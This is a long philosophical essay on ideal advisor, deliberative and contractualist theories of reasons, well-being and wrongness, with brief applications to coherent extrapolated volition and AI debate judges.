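Railton answers that we have good reason to listen to somebody who knows more than we do and who also has, in a line Sobel quotes, "the deepest sort of identification with one's fate". In support, he observes that when you want something but wonder whether it would be good for you, you probably suspect that you know too little or that a few striking features have captivated you. You would worry less if you learned that a fully informed version of you would still want you to want it, and more if you learned the opposite.

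This is convincing about Lonnie, whose advisor shares his wish to feel better and just knows more about how to bring it about. In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati asked what happens when full information changes what people care about. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, illustrates her argument with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person must connect with what she cares about.
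2. Her advisor must fully comprehend her options, including how much her bluntness hurts her friends.
3. To comprehend that fully, the advisor must empathize with the friends.
4. The person herself may lack empathy, and so may not care about what moves the advisor.
5. So the advisor's wishes may not connect with what she cares about.

Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate. Such a person doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

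The advisor with the refined palate can allow for mine because the refinement gives the advisor no new wishes about what I should drink. But empathy may well give the advisor new wishes about how the blunt person should treat her friends, so even an advisor who knows that she doesn't care about their feelings can want her to be gentler.

Norlin replies that whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is an empirical question, and that Rosati's arguments count only against theories that require the advisor to know everything about the options. A theory that required the advisor to know only as much as the person can know might avoid these arguments, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept it.

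Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's related complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and leave out her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu proposes to count these ideals among her motives. The blunt person then has grounds of her own to listen to an empathetic advisor if she wishes she were more considerate, but not if she is content as she is. That seems right, but it means that the advisor's authority comes at least partly from the actual person and not just from the extra information. Rosati's own remedy makes this explicit by requiring the ordinary self to accept the way we idealize her.

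Railton anticipated part of the problem. He concedes in a note that giving a person so much information "may perturb his psychology" in ways that alter what we wanted to observe. He treats this as a measurement problem. Asking people about their ordinary preferences can also change those preferences, but we don't conclude that they have none. We need a "perturbation theory" to correct for the interference.

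He can say this because he doesn't think the advisor's wishes make anything good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, and the advisor's wishes only indicate that they are. The advisor is like the wine critic who favours all the good wines without making any of them good, so a distorted wish would be a mistaken indication of what is good for Lonnie and wouldn't change what is good for him.

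But to correct a reading, we need some idea of the true one. We can work out how much a thermometer cools the liquid we put it in because we know what heat is apart from thermometers. For Railton, the facts that make something good for Lonnie are the ones Lonnie-Plus would draw on in forming his wishes, but an advisor with different concerns would draw on different facts. Suppose a judge comes out of a debate about factory farming caring much more about chickens. She may have noticed something that mattered all along, or the debate may have given her a new concern, and her verdict is the same either way.

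Sušnik asks why the advisor has to be me. If good advice requires only knowledge and sound reasoning, any ideally placed stranger could give it, which makes it unclear in what sense my reasons depend on my own desires. Railton can reply that a stranger does not identify with my fate, but Rosati's argument suggests that my fully informed self might also be something of a stranger to me.

### Whether one advisor can know every life

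Rosati's second argument is that no such advisor could exist. Tasting licorice ice cream and then peach doesn't normally change your tastes, so you can compare them. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them, and fully appreciating each life takes a certain sort of person. Rosati thinks an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no independent personality would be left to prefer one of them. Norlin objects that she hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems.

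Sobel had published a more detailed argument in 1994. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a post that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, explains it clearly. Sobel claims that some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. He then looks for a way the advisor could learn about all the lives open to a person.

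The advisor can't learn what each of the possible lives is like by living them one after another. Somebody who remembers fifty years in large cities can't find out what it is like to have known only one village. The most plausible alternative is for the advisor to forget each life before the next one begins, then recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. The advisor ends up with a single point of view shaped by all the lives, which may be a poor one from which to judge the village. The procedure might also drive the advisor insane. We could require that the advisor stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad.

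Another problem is that people's outlooks change over time, so the idealized version of you today may give different advice from the idealized version of you next year. It seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them, and we could combine their advice only if we knew how much weight each should get.

Defenders of full information have several answers, which gwern surveys in *Against utilitarianism*. Anton Tupa denies that you have to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it, since factual knowledge about the life may be enough. Stephen Campbell would have the advisor compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for a person, so some disagreement among advisors may just mean that there is no single best life. gwern thinks Sobel's argument assumes the advisor must never make a mistake, and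 that without this assumption, an advisor with incomplete experience is acceptable.

This last answer seems right for anyone who uses the advisor as evidence of what is good. Someone who holds that the advisor's wishes make things good can't give it, because on that view the advisor has nothing to be mistaken about.

The 2013 post uses the same distinction to defend a proposal about AI. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI system should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. According to crazy88 and a coauthor, the part of the proposal about individuals is a method for finding out what a person values, so the method can tolerate some error. They consider simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and trade in a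 kind of parliament, an idea inspired by Nick Bostrom. No version needs amnesia, and voting combines their views into one decision.

They admit that none of the members could compare their own life with all the others. The result also depends on who is chosen as a member. If most of the possible paths led to insanity, choosing members at random would produce "a vote by the mad".

Sobel has become less sure of the argument. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book reprints the 1994 paper with a postscript in which he doubts that basing a person's good on her desires requires putting so much experience into one mind. The argument is a serious problem for theorists who take "full information" literally, but only a minor one for those whose advisor simply knows a good deal more than we do.

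Sobel's other worry in 1994 was that an advisor who has known a kind of perfection may look at our lives as we would look at our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. crazy88 and the co-author explain that advice favouring death could sometimes be right, but the advisor may be reacting to the contrast between the two lives and not to how good or bad ours is. They think this objection plausibly applies to the parliament as well.

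*Against utilitarianism* dismisses the worry as anthropomorphic, since an ideal system for judging lives need not feel contempt. That may be true, but Railton's advisor is a human being with more information, and humans do feel contempt. We could stipulate that the advisor is sympathetic, but we would then need to say how sympathetic, and we would be tempted to choose the amount that gives the answers we already accept. Railton's wording offers some protection, because the advisor has to consider what he would want in A's place. Yet Railton concedes that the advisor may be psychologically unable to set aside his present desires while doing so.

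### Keeping the advisor close to the actual person

Steven Arkonovich defends the older, deliberative accounts, on which a person's reasons depend on where their deliberation would lead, against the charge that they commit the conditional fallacy. He argues that advisor accounts are prone to a closely related error, which they can avoid only by accepting the basic motivation behind deliberative accounts. He concludes that advisor accounts do not substantially depart from deliberative accounts or substantially improve on them.

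The blunt person shows how an error of this kind could arise:

*She has reason to be gentler if and only if, if she were fully informed, she would want her actual self to be gentler.*

Suppose that nothing she cares about now supports being gentler, and that informing her would create the concern behind the wish. The right-hand side is then true only because meeting the condition would change her. She is like the tough plastic cup, which isn't fragile now even though the sorcerer would turn it brittle at the first blow. Her advisor's wish is no evidence of what she values now. The natural way to exclude such wishes is to require that the advice be reached by sound reasoning from motives she already has, which is the idea deliberative accounts began with.

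In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) builds a requirement of this kind into the advice model. Her proposal answers R. M. Hare's question, quoted by Sušnik, of whether your likes and dislikes are "part of the shoes or not" when I imagine myself in your shoes. She thinks some of them are. She calls a desire motivated if it rests on another desire, and unmotivated if it doesn't. If I just woke up wanting to be at the beach, and I want to take the number 5 bus to get there, my desire to take the bus is motivated and my desire to be at the beach is unmotivated.

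Reasoning can undermine a motivated desire, for instance by showing that the number 5 doesn't go to the beach. It can't undermine an unmotivated desire in that way. So the advisor should treat the unmotivated desires as part of the person's circumstances and examine the rest. In a famous case of Williams's, a man wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. His advisor would respect his desire for a gin and tonic and disregard his desire to drink from that glass. Tubert's formula is this:

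*A has reason to do X if and only if a version of A who deliberates soundly would advise A to do X, given what A is capable of doing and A's unmotivated desires.*

This resembles Lewis's repair but avoids the contradiction his method led to in the case of the woman who needs the library, because the advisor knows what is in the books and the woman she advises doesn't.

Tubert can also answer Johnson's complaint about motivation. I may not know that the number 5 bus is the fastest way to the beach, but my desire to get there quickly could move me to take it. The advisor adds only the reasoning that connects the bus to a motive I already have. One might then ask why we still need the advisor, if the person's own motives and sound deliberation are enough. Tubert replies that some people are in circumstances that include being unable to deliberate soundly. We can't ask what a sound deliberator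 would do while deliberating unsoundly, but we can ask what she would advise someone in that condition. If Tubert is right, advisor accounts do improve on deliberative accounts, even though they take their main idea from them.

Her formula also bases the empathetic advisor's advice on the blunt person's own desires, as long as the advisor may not add concerns of her own. If the blunt person wants to keep her friends, the advisor can point out that her bluntness drives them away. But the advisor's new sympathy for the friends is no basis for advising the blunt person to be gentler if that would serve none of the blunt person's desires.

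But the advisor also has to allow for what the person can recognise and respond to. Tubert argues that this follows from the squash example. If the advisor must take into account that the player can't control himself, she must also take into account that some considerations could never move him. Advising people to act on considerations they can't respond to would be like advising them to fly to work by opening their wings. This creates a problem with the man who thinks he is James Bond. If he really can't recognise his delusion, Tubert's advisor can't tell him to see a doctor because of it, and the formula seems to imply that the delusion gives him no reason to see one. The example model was criticised for giving the same verdict about deluded people.

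Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, derives a related limit from Railton's formula. My informed self can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and whether a desire would be rational for me depends on how I could come to have it. If an AI system gives a user the winning answer without the debate, the user may have no rational way to come to want what the answer recommends, even if the judge had an excellent one.

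Tubert's treatment of unmotivated desires also causes a problem when the desire is cruel. Her example is a craving for pickles, but somebody might have an equally basic desire to see a neighbouring group humiliated. The advisor would have to treat that desire as fixed, and she might have to advise acting on it unless it conflicted with the person's other desires. Railton accepts a similar result about what is good for a person. He says that some people might have an interest in things we find repulsive, and that we can object to cruel desires because they are not morally good. That reply is reasonable in a theory of a person's good, but in a theory of moral correctness it would require another standard. Irving and Askell wanted to remove biases in favour of one's own group, and it is unclear whether Tubert's advisor could remove a bias that didn't rest on a mistake.

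We could run an AI debate on either of Smith's models. In the longer vacation debate from the last section, the judge ended up caring about prestige instead of warmth. On the example model, the judge votes for the more prestigious destination. On Tubert's version of the advice model, the judge would use what they had learned from the debate about passports and temperatures to choose for somebody who still wants to be warm. Developers could instruct judges to vote this way, but judges could follow the instruction only if they could set aside a concern they had just acquired, which Railton doubted A+ could do.

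## Taking a conversation or an agreement as the standard

The advisors in the last section form wishes about an actual person but never speak to her. She doesn't hear the advice, so it may have no connection with her motives, which was Johnson's complaint. In 2014 Kate Manne proposed a theory in which the advisor does speak to her, and her reasons depend on where the conversation would leave her:

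*A has a reason to do X only if A would be at least somewhat motivated to do X after someone had reasoned with A, in an ideal way, about what to do.*

Manne's theory is a form of internalism, the view that people's reasons depend on motives they have or could reach. The formula uses "only if" and not "if and only if", so every reason must meet its condition, but it leaves open whether everything that meets the condition is a reason.

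### Being reasoned with

Hyun describes Manne's ideal advisor as a human being who has all the relevant information and reasons as well as any human could. The advisor is also wise, virtuous, well disposed towards A, and ideally suited to getting through to A.

Brunero, in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, reconstructs Manne's argument for the theory. It relies on P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a partner in conversation and treating him as a problem to manage. In outline:

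1. A's reasons are the considerations that A's ideal advisor would offer while reasoning with A.
2. If you keep offering someone a consideration that you know will never move him, you are managing him and no longer reasoning with him.
3. The ideal advisor knows A's motives, and so knows in advance which considerations would never move A.
4. The advisor would therefore not offer those considerations, and they are not reasons for A.

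Bernard Williams imagined a husband who treats his wife badly and whose motives could not lead him to be kinder, even through sound deliberation. If no conversation could move him either, Manne's theory implies that he has no reason to change. She accepts this, though she finds it sad.

One might object that Bernie does have a reason and that mentioning it to him is merely useless. Brunero points out that this begs the question against Manne, who starts from what people do when they reason with each other and denies that a reason could apply to someone if there would never be any point in offering it. He suggests a better reply, that we also reason *about* people. Two friends listing the pros and cons of Bernie's going to UCLA may include advantages he will never care about. They seem to be listing reasons, and it is unclear why we should work out what reasons are from conversations with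 Bernie and ignore conversations about him.

Brunero also applies the theory to beliefs. Propaganda may have made someone so dogmatic that even an ideal advisor could not get her to accept the evidence. If we treated reasons for belief as Manne treats reasons for action, she would have no reason to believe what the evidence supports. But brainwashing seems bad largely because it makes people unable to respond to reasons they still have.

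In *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Asarnow (2019) questions what the advisor may correct. Bernard orders gin, gets gasoline and takes a sip. Philippa is robbing a bank and shoots a guard because the robbery will otherwise fail. Both act sensibly given what they believe and want. According to theories like Manne's, Bernard had no reason to sip but Philippa had a reason to shoot, because the advisor corrects people's factual mistakes but not their values. Asarnow argues that this difference is hard to justify without controversial assumptions about ethics or knowledge.

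A natural defence is that Bernard still has his own goals after the correction, while a Philippa with better values would have different ones. That explains why the corrected Bernard can speak for Bernard, but not why a mistake about what matters can give Philippa a reason when a mistake about a drink gives Bernard none.

### When talking removes the motive

Hyun's counterexamples don't depend on anyone having bad values. In one, Ms. Introvert gets lonely if she goes too long without talking to anybody, but all social contact exhausts her, and she needs weeks to recover. She is lonely after a long time alone, and her best friend from high school is in town.

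*Ms. Introvert has a reason to call her friend only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to call after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her.*

She has an excellent reason to call. But after talking the matter over with an advisor, she will have had enough company and will want to be left alone, so the theory implies that she has no reason to call. Hyun's other counterexample is Mrs. Prideful, from the second section. Meeting such a rational advisor would remove even her motive to eat.

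These cases differ from that of the woman who needs the library. She loses her motive because of what she learns, so a theorist can try to limit that. Ms. Introvert loses hers because somebody talked to her, and would have lost it even if they had talked only about the weather.

Manne had considered the library kind of problem. Hyun illustrates her answer with Mr. Thirsty, who, like the man in Williams's case, mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass. By the end of a full conversation with an informed advisor he will already know, and so will have no motive to find out. Manne suggests that we should also count shorter conversations. The advisor could tell Mr. Thirsty that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks and ask whether he would like to know what it does contain. He says yes, and the advisor recommends that he find out. If the conversation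 stops there, he has the motive. Hyun takes Manne's considered view to be this:

*A has a reason to do X only if there is some conversation with an ideal advisor, perhaps a short one, that would leave A at least somewhat motivated to do X.*

Hyun finds this plausible for Mr. Thirsty, but it makes the theory less informative. We also wanted to say that Mr. Thirsty has no reason to drink the petrol, because an advisor could easily talk him out of it. But if the conversation stopped after the advisor remarked on how hot the day was, he would still be eager to drink. Manne could say that no ideal conversation would stop there, but then she needs a rule about when a conversation may stop, because the stopping point can affect the result. It can also affect the result of an AI debate that changes its judge's mind more than once.

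Short conversations don't help with Hyun's own examples. He stipulates that even the briefest exchange exhausts Ms. Introvert, and that Mrs. Prideful becomes depressed as soon as she starts talking to someone more rational. A defender of Manne might have the advisor hide her intelligence from Mrs. Prideful, since the ideal advisor is meant to be good at getting through to people. But no disguise would help Ms. Introvert, because a conversation with anyone would use up her appetite for company.

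Hyun concludes that the first step of Manne's argument is mistaken. Ms. Introvert's loneliness is a reason for her to call her friend, but her advisor could not appropriately mention it, because she stops being lonely once the advisor is talking to her. So a consideration can be a reason even if no advisor would offer it. Hyun agrees with Manne that reasons and reasoning with people must be closely connected, but he thinks we can explain the connection the other way round. To reason with someone is to help her recognise reasons she has anyway. This puts the advisor in the position of the wine critic from the first section.

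Mark Schroeder has a less extreme example, which Brunero discusses. Nate loves surprise parties but hates them when they don't surprise him. His friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him, which is plausibly a reason for him to go in, but the reason disappears if anyone tells him about it. Hille Paakkunainen denies that he has such a reason. She argues that he could act on it only by accident, however wise and well informed he was, and she finds it hard to believe that anyone's reasons could be like that. Brunero replies that Nate ought to go in, and that what he ought to do depends on his reasons. Nate also need not go in by accident, because a friend could send him in to fetch a coat. He would then do what he has reason to do without knowing the reason.

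### What perfect deliberators would agree on

Manne's theory concerns one person's reasons. Contractualists use a similar idea to explain right and wrong for everybody, with an agreement as the standard. A few of them, such as Gilbert Harman, appeal to agreements that people have actually made, but most appeal to the agreement people would make under better conditions. In Southwood's version, called deliberative contractualism, the formula is roughly this:

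*An act is wrong if and only if, if we were all perfectly rational deliberators and had to agree on a common code to live by, we would agree on a code that forbids it.*

"We" includes at least every living person who is competent to deliberate. To live by a code, people have to obey it and internalise its principles, so that they come to care about those principles and hold themselves and each other to account.

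Perfect deliberators follow three kinds of norm. *Communicative* norms require them to be sincere, intelligible and open when they exchange information. *Discursive* norms require them to try to persuade each other when they argue, while remaining open to persuasion themselves. *Reflective* norms require each of them to examine their own beliefs and desires, make them coherent, and be ready to change them. Suikkanen explains that the deliberators start with the desires and beliefs we actually have. But since they have to rethink those attitudes, they may end up valuing different things from us.

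Suikkanen argues that the theory commits the conditional fallacy. Perfect deliberators never settle disagreements by coercion, and they all know this. He thinks they would therefore have no reason to include a rule against coercion in their code. The code is meant to resolve conflicts between them, and coercion causes none. The rule would also make the code longer, and so harder to learn and teach, without changing what anyone did. But if their code doesn't forbid coercion, the theory implies that coercion isn't wrong for us, who do coerce each other.

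Southwood gives two answers. First, the deliberators might change, and a rule against coercion could make them less likely ever to be tempted by it. Second, and more importantly, people use rules to express what they value as well as to control behaviour. Even in a society where torture was very unlikely, people could want a rule against it to declare that they won't put up with treating a person that way.

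Suikkanen grants that the appeal to expression probably avoids the conditional fallacy, but asks whose values the rule would express. If they are ours, then what is wrong depends on our own moral commitments, and coercion might have been acceptable if those commitments had been different. If they are the perfect deliberators' values, we don't know what the deliberators would want to express, and we can't assume that they would want to condemn coercion just because the theory requires it.

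This seems too pessimistic about people who start out with our attitudes. Most of us already object to coercion, and it is hard to see why sincere and open discussion would make us stop. The worry is more serious on questions where long deliberation might greatly change people's values, because there we can't use our present values to predict what they would declare.

Southwood thinks the problem can be raised more simply. Perfect deliberators will sometimes disagree, and will need rules for settling it. Since they are good at deliberating, the sensible rule for them is to talk until everyone has had a say and they have settled on the best argument. If that rule is in their code, we are morally required to settle our disagreements by long, inclusive and perfectly rational deliberation.

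Often we can't deliberate ideally. There may be too little time, the people affected may live too far apart, and many of us don't reason well enough. Southwood accepts that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. We don't have a duty to try, either. People who attempt a long discussion when they have ten minutes will probably settle nothing, and the loudest person may win in an imperfect imitation of ideal deliberation. A quick vote would often be better, although perfect deliberators might have little use for one.

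### Agreeing on how to live as we are

It seems to make no sense to solve this problem by copying Smith's advice model and having the perfect deliberators agree on a code for us instead of for themselves. You can want your neighbour to give up smoking, but only he can decide that he will. An agreement is a decision that people make together, so the deliberators can agree only on how they themselves will live. They could encourage us to follow a code or punish us for breaking it, but they can't decide that we will live by it. Perhaps we could authorise them to decide for us, but nobody has done so.

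Southwood's solution is that people can make decisions about what to do in conditions they are not in. You can decide on Friday to take ibuprofen if you drink too much on Saturday. You can even decide to give up your profession if you suffer a brain injury, though you expect never to have one. In the same way, perfect deliberators can decide how to live if they have our limitations:

*An act is wrong if and only if, if we were all perfectly rational deliberators, we would agree to live by a code that forbids it insofar as we had the characteristics and circumstances that we actually have.*

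The deliberators no longer have a reason to require perfect deliberation, because they know that people like us can't manage it. They would choose rules that work for hurried and fallible people. They also have a reason to forbid coercion, since people with our characteristics do coerce each other. The formula therefore answers Suikkanen's original objection without appealing to what rules express.

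### When the standard gives way

Now that the deliberators take account of what we are like, they might take too much account of it. Southwood calls this the concessional fallacy. A theory commits this fallacy if it gives wrong answers because the imagined situation resembles ours in ways that should make no difference to what is right.

His example is giving to people in dire need. Suppose that affluent people have a duty to give n% of their income, and that almost none of them do. The deliberators have to agree on what to do if they are in our circumstances, and they know that in our circumstances hardly anyone gives n%. It seems odd to decide to do something that you know you won't do. Southwood considers three explanations of the oddness:

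- It may be impossible, because you can decide only what you regard as still open.
- It may be irrational. Southwood would love to play cricket for Australia, but since he is virtually certain that he never will, it would be irrational of him to decide to.
- It may be possible and rational but inappropriate, because the decision would be pointless, or insincere if he announced it.

Whichever is right, we might expect our stinginess to lead the deliberators to settle for a smaller amount, (n − m)%. The theory would then imply that our duty is to give only (n − m)%, although we assumed that it is to give n%.

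This problem comes from using a decision as the standard instead of a wish. An ideal advisor doesn't have the problem, at least not in this form, because she can want you to give n% even if she knows that you won't.

Suikkanen's intuition is instead that the deliberators would agree to give far more than n%, because there is so much suffering in our world and so few people are helping. Southwood finds this plausible for some kinds of contractualism but less so for others. If Suikkanen is right, the theory still gives the wrong answer, because it would require people to give too much.

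Southwood's reply to the concessional objection depends on the difference between two claims:

(a) Given what we are like, we won't give n%.

(b) Given what we are like, we wouldn't give n% even if we agreed to live by a principle that required it.

The deliberators know that (a) is true. But only (b) would make it odd for them to agree to the principle, and (a) doesn't imply (b).

The equivalent of (b) is true of some acts. Most of us could not bowl a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour, even if we had solemnly agreed to and a genocide would happen if we didn't. But since we can't do it, we have no duty to, so a theory is not wrong if it doesn't require it.

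Southwood sees two possible explanations for why we won't do something that we *can* do. One is that we won't decide to do it. He is very unlikely to give up philosophy and become a labourer, for example, but only because he is very unlikely to choose to. If he did choose to, he probably would. The other is that we would decide to do it and then stop trying. Southwood would never finish the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, whom he finds insufferably dull. But he might if he had agreed with other people to finish them and had internalised a principle that required it, because internalising a principle plausibly involves becoming disposed to try to comply with it. Neither explanation supports (b), so the fact that affluent people don't give n% is no reason to think that they still wouldn't if they had agreed to.

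This is a good answer for charitable giving, since many people who give little could give more if they and everyone around them took the duty seriously. But it relies on the same kind of conditional that caused the original problem. We have to ask what people like us would do if they had internalised the principle, but internalising it would make them somewhat different from us.

Southwood begins his paper with Susan Wolf's example of how such conditionals go wrong. A woman attacked on a dark street would have screamed if she had chosen to, but she was too frightened to choose, so she was not able to scream. Similarly, a man might treat foreigners fairly if he internalised a principle of fairness, but his upbringing may have left him unable to internalise it. Claim (b) is false of him, so nothing in Southwood's reply stops the deliberators from including the principle. If they did, the theory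 would give him a duty he can't fulfil. Southwood could have the deliberators also consider which principles we are able to internalise, but he would then have to distinguish people who can't give up a prejudice from people who won't, which is much harder than measuring how fast they can bowl.

Another worry is that the theory may no longer guide people who fall short. Suppose one person gives nothing and another gives (n − m)%. Both do wrong, but the second does better, and not only by coming closer to n%. The code can't simply require (n − m)%, because anyone who gives exactly that much isn't giving n%. Southwood therefore adds principles for people who have broken other principles. For example, people who don't give n% must give (n − m)%, and people who shout at their spouse must apologise and be especially kind afterwards.

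Even with principles of this kind, the deliberators would need to decide what to do in our circumstances. If they agreed for all circumstances that everyone must deliberate perfectly, and that those who won't must settle their disagreements in some other way, we would still violate the duty to deliberate perfectly whenever we took a quick vote. If they dropped that duty and kept only rules for people who fall short, they would also have to drop the duty to give n%, and nobody who gave less would be doing anything wrong.

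### Counting the cost of moral education

Suikkanen finds a related problem in a theory inspired by T. M. Scanlon that doesn't appeal to an agreement. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that nobody could reasonably reject. To find that code, we imagine, for each possible code, a world where everybody has internalised it, and see how people's lives go. Someone whose life goes badly because of a code has an objection to it, and the worse the burden, the stronger the objection. We then compare the strongest objection to each code and choose the code for which that objection is weakest.

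The theory easily explains why coercion is wrong, because a world whose code permits coercion has victims with serious objections, and a world whose code forbids it does not. But suppose Rick, who lies, cheats and steals but would like to be a better person, could take a course that would make him more virtuous. Surely he ought to take it, but the theory can't explain why. In the imagined worlds, everyone has already internalised a decent code, so nobody needs the course. A rule that people like Rick must take it would help no one there and would be one more thing to learn.

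Suikkanen thinks the mistake is to assume that everyone has internalised the code. He proposes that each code have two parts. The *basic element* says how people should act, and the *inculcation element* says how they should bring up their children to accept the code and what to do about those who don't accept it. The more effort each generation puts into teaching the code, the larger the share of the next generation that accepts it. Suikkanen assumes that this share eventually settles at a stable level for each combination of the two parts, and he proposes that we compare people's lives at that level.

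More teaching means fewer thefts and broken promises, but it also takes time and energy, and beyond a certain point it interferes with freedom of conscience and speech. The best code would therefore probably leave some people unconvinced. Since that world would include people like Rick, its code would include rules about how they should improve themselves and how others should help them.

Other philosophers have proposed different ways of allowing for people who don't accept a code:

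| Proposal | Level of acceptance | Suikkanen's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Hooker | 90% of each new generation | The number is arbitrary, and any duty to teach would exist only to reach it. |
| Derek Parfit | Every level, with the best code winning at each | There may be no code that is best at every level. |
| Michael Ridge | The average over all levels | We can't assess a demanding programme of teaching at a low level of acceptance, because the programme would raise the level. |

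Suikkanen's own proposal has the advantage of allowing only for the wrongdoing that would remain after the best moral education people could reasonably provide, rather than for however much there happens to be. But he admits that it works only if no method of teaching that took few resources would convince everyone. With such a method, the imagined world would again contain nobody like Rick, and the theory could not require the actual Rick to take his course. That would be strange, because the actual Rick never received that teaching and is no better for it.

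### Which facts about people should count

A standard that takes no account of what people are like will give them duties that don't suit them, while one that allows for everything about them will excuse their faults. Southwood thinks these errors are behind the familiar complaints in political philosophy that some theories are utopian and others too accommodating. His own theory is meant to avoid both errors by having ideal people choose the rules that non-ideal people have to live by.

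This still requires a way to tell which facts about us the rules should allow for. Lack of time is a good reason to settle for a quick vote, but lack of generosity is not a good reason to give less to the poor. Southwood distinguishes the two by what we can do, since we can't make the day longer but we can give more money away. But ability doesn't settle every case. Most parents could probably learn to care less about their own children and more about other people's. Whether they ought to depends on whether their partiality is a fault. If the deliberators have to know that before they can choose a code, their agreement can't be what makes it a fault.

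## Idealizing less, or not at all

Southwood's deliberators may need some of the answers in advance. David Enoch developed a related, more general worry in *Why Idealize?* (2005), arguing that philosophers who think our responses make things valuable have no good reason to idealize the person who responds.

### Why a watch needs a good battery

As Sobel reports the argument, Enoch starts with someone who checks his watch for the time. He can make this method more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These are improvements because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. But suppose the time were, by definition, whatever the watch showed. Then the watch would be right even with a dying battery, and this reason for charging the battery would disappear.

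The wine critic from the first section is like an ordinary watch in that he tracks something independent of him, so it makes sense to want him sober and experienced. But in an idealized-judge theory, there is no independent value for the judge to miss, so it is unclear what could be wrong with an uninformed judge's response.

Enoch considers three other reasons to idealize:

- *It gives better answers.* Enoch grants this for the sake of argument. But there are many possible theories that would give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Otherwise the theorist has just started from actual responses, disliked some of the results and patched the theory.
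- *We do it in everyday life.* When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the response they then have. David Lewis defended idealization in this way. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, at least implicitly, in independent facts about value that a clearer view would reveal. Even if that belief is false, it is the best explanation of what they do.
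- *Our everyday idea of value is confused, and the theory offers a replacement.* Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't harm this answer.

That is a large concession, because Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories with roughly this aim. Still, anyone who proposes a replacement has to explain why one kind of judge rather than another should define it.

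Enoch also thinks that the motivations for response-based theories favour actual responses. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that engages that person, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch takes both ideas to be about people as they are. Theorists therefore seem to face a dilemma. They can count actual desires, which fits these motivations but gives the wrong answer about the polluted river, or get better answers by counting idealized desires without a principled reason to idealize.

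### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel doubts that philosophers idealize in order to reach answers they already accept. Someone trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose a fully informed judge, because it is so hard to know what such a judge would want.

His own explanation starts with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. We could do all this without having any favourite in mind for her. These precautions improve the test even if only her own response makes a flavour her favourite, because there is already a fact about what each flavour tastes like to her, and they help her respond to it.

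So there is a fact about what the option is like, and a better-informed judge can get it right. In another of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She does want to marry him, but she is attracted to a marriage she has imagined. Sobel thinks a desire is more genuinely for its object if it would survive accurate information. If someone's good depends on what she wants, we have a reason to look for the desires that are really for the things she would get.

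He also denies that actual desires are the natural default. If you would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits you as you are, even if you have never tasted it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might give them a new desire. People also disown some of their actual desires, so counting every actual desire equally is a poor way to ensure that a person's good isn't alien to her.

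Enoch wasn't persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in such a theory.

Sobel's answer seems good, but it justifies less idealization than many theorists want. It gives us a reason to tell the judge what the options are like, including how it would feel to live with them, but not to make her kinder or more consistent. Sobel accepts a limit of this sort, saying that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't ensure an accurate forecast. Of the three improvements that Irving and Askell imagined, adding knowledge clearly qualifies, while removing biases and allowing unlimited time to think qualify only when they help the judge see the options accurately.

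Ice cream is also an easy case, because the taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and she learns from the test which one that is. A referee raised this point with Sobel, and Donald Hubin's theory builds on it. Hubin counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information only to work out how she can get it. Sobel replies that Enoch can't rely on this distinction, because Enoch also challenges Hubin to explain why only some desires count.

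That is fair to Enoch, but the distinction still matters. Suppose the judge who came to care more about chickens had seen accurate footage of factory farms. Sobel's argument favours her new response over her old one, because she is now responding to the farms as they are. But she may have come to value something new in the same moment that she understood the farms better, and his argument doesn't separate the two changes.

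### Asking the ordinary self

Connie Rosati, who doubted that a fully informed self could speak for the ordinary one, proposed a test for which idealized selves can. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she calls the resulting view two-tier internalism. Sobel quotes the test, which comes to roughly this:

*X is good for A only if there are conditions C such that (1) under C, A would care about X for her actual self, and (2) under ordinary optimal conditions, A would care about the fact that she would do so.*

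Ordinary optimal conditions are the best conditions people can normally attain for thinking about what to care about. Presumably A is sober, rested and in no hurry, but she has no superhuman knowledge.

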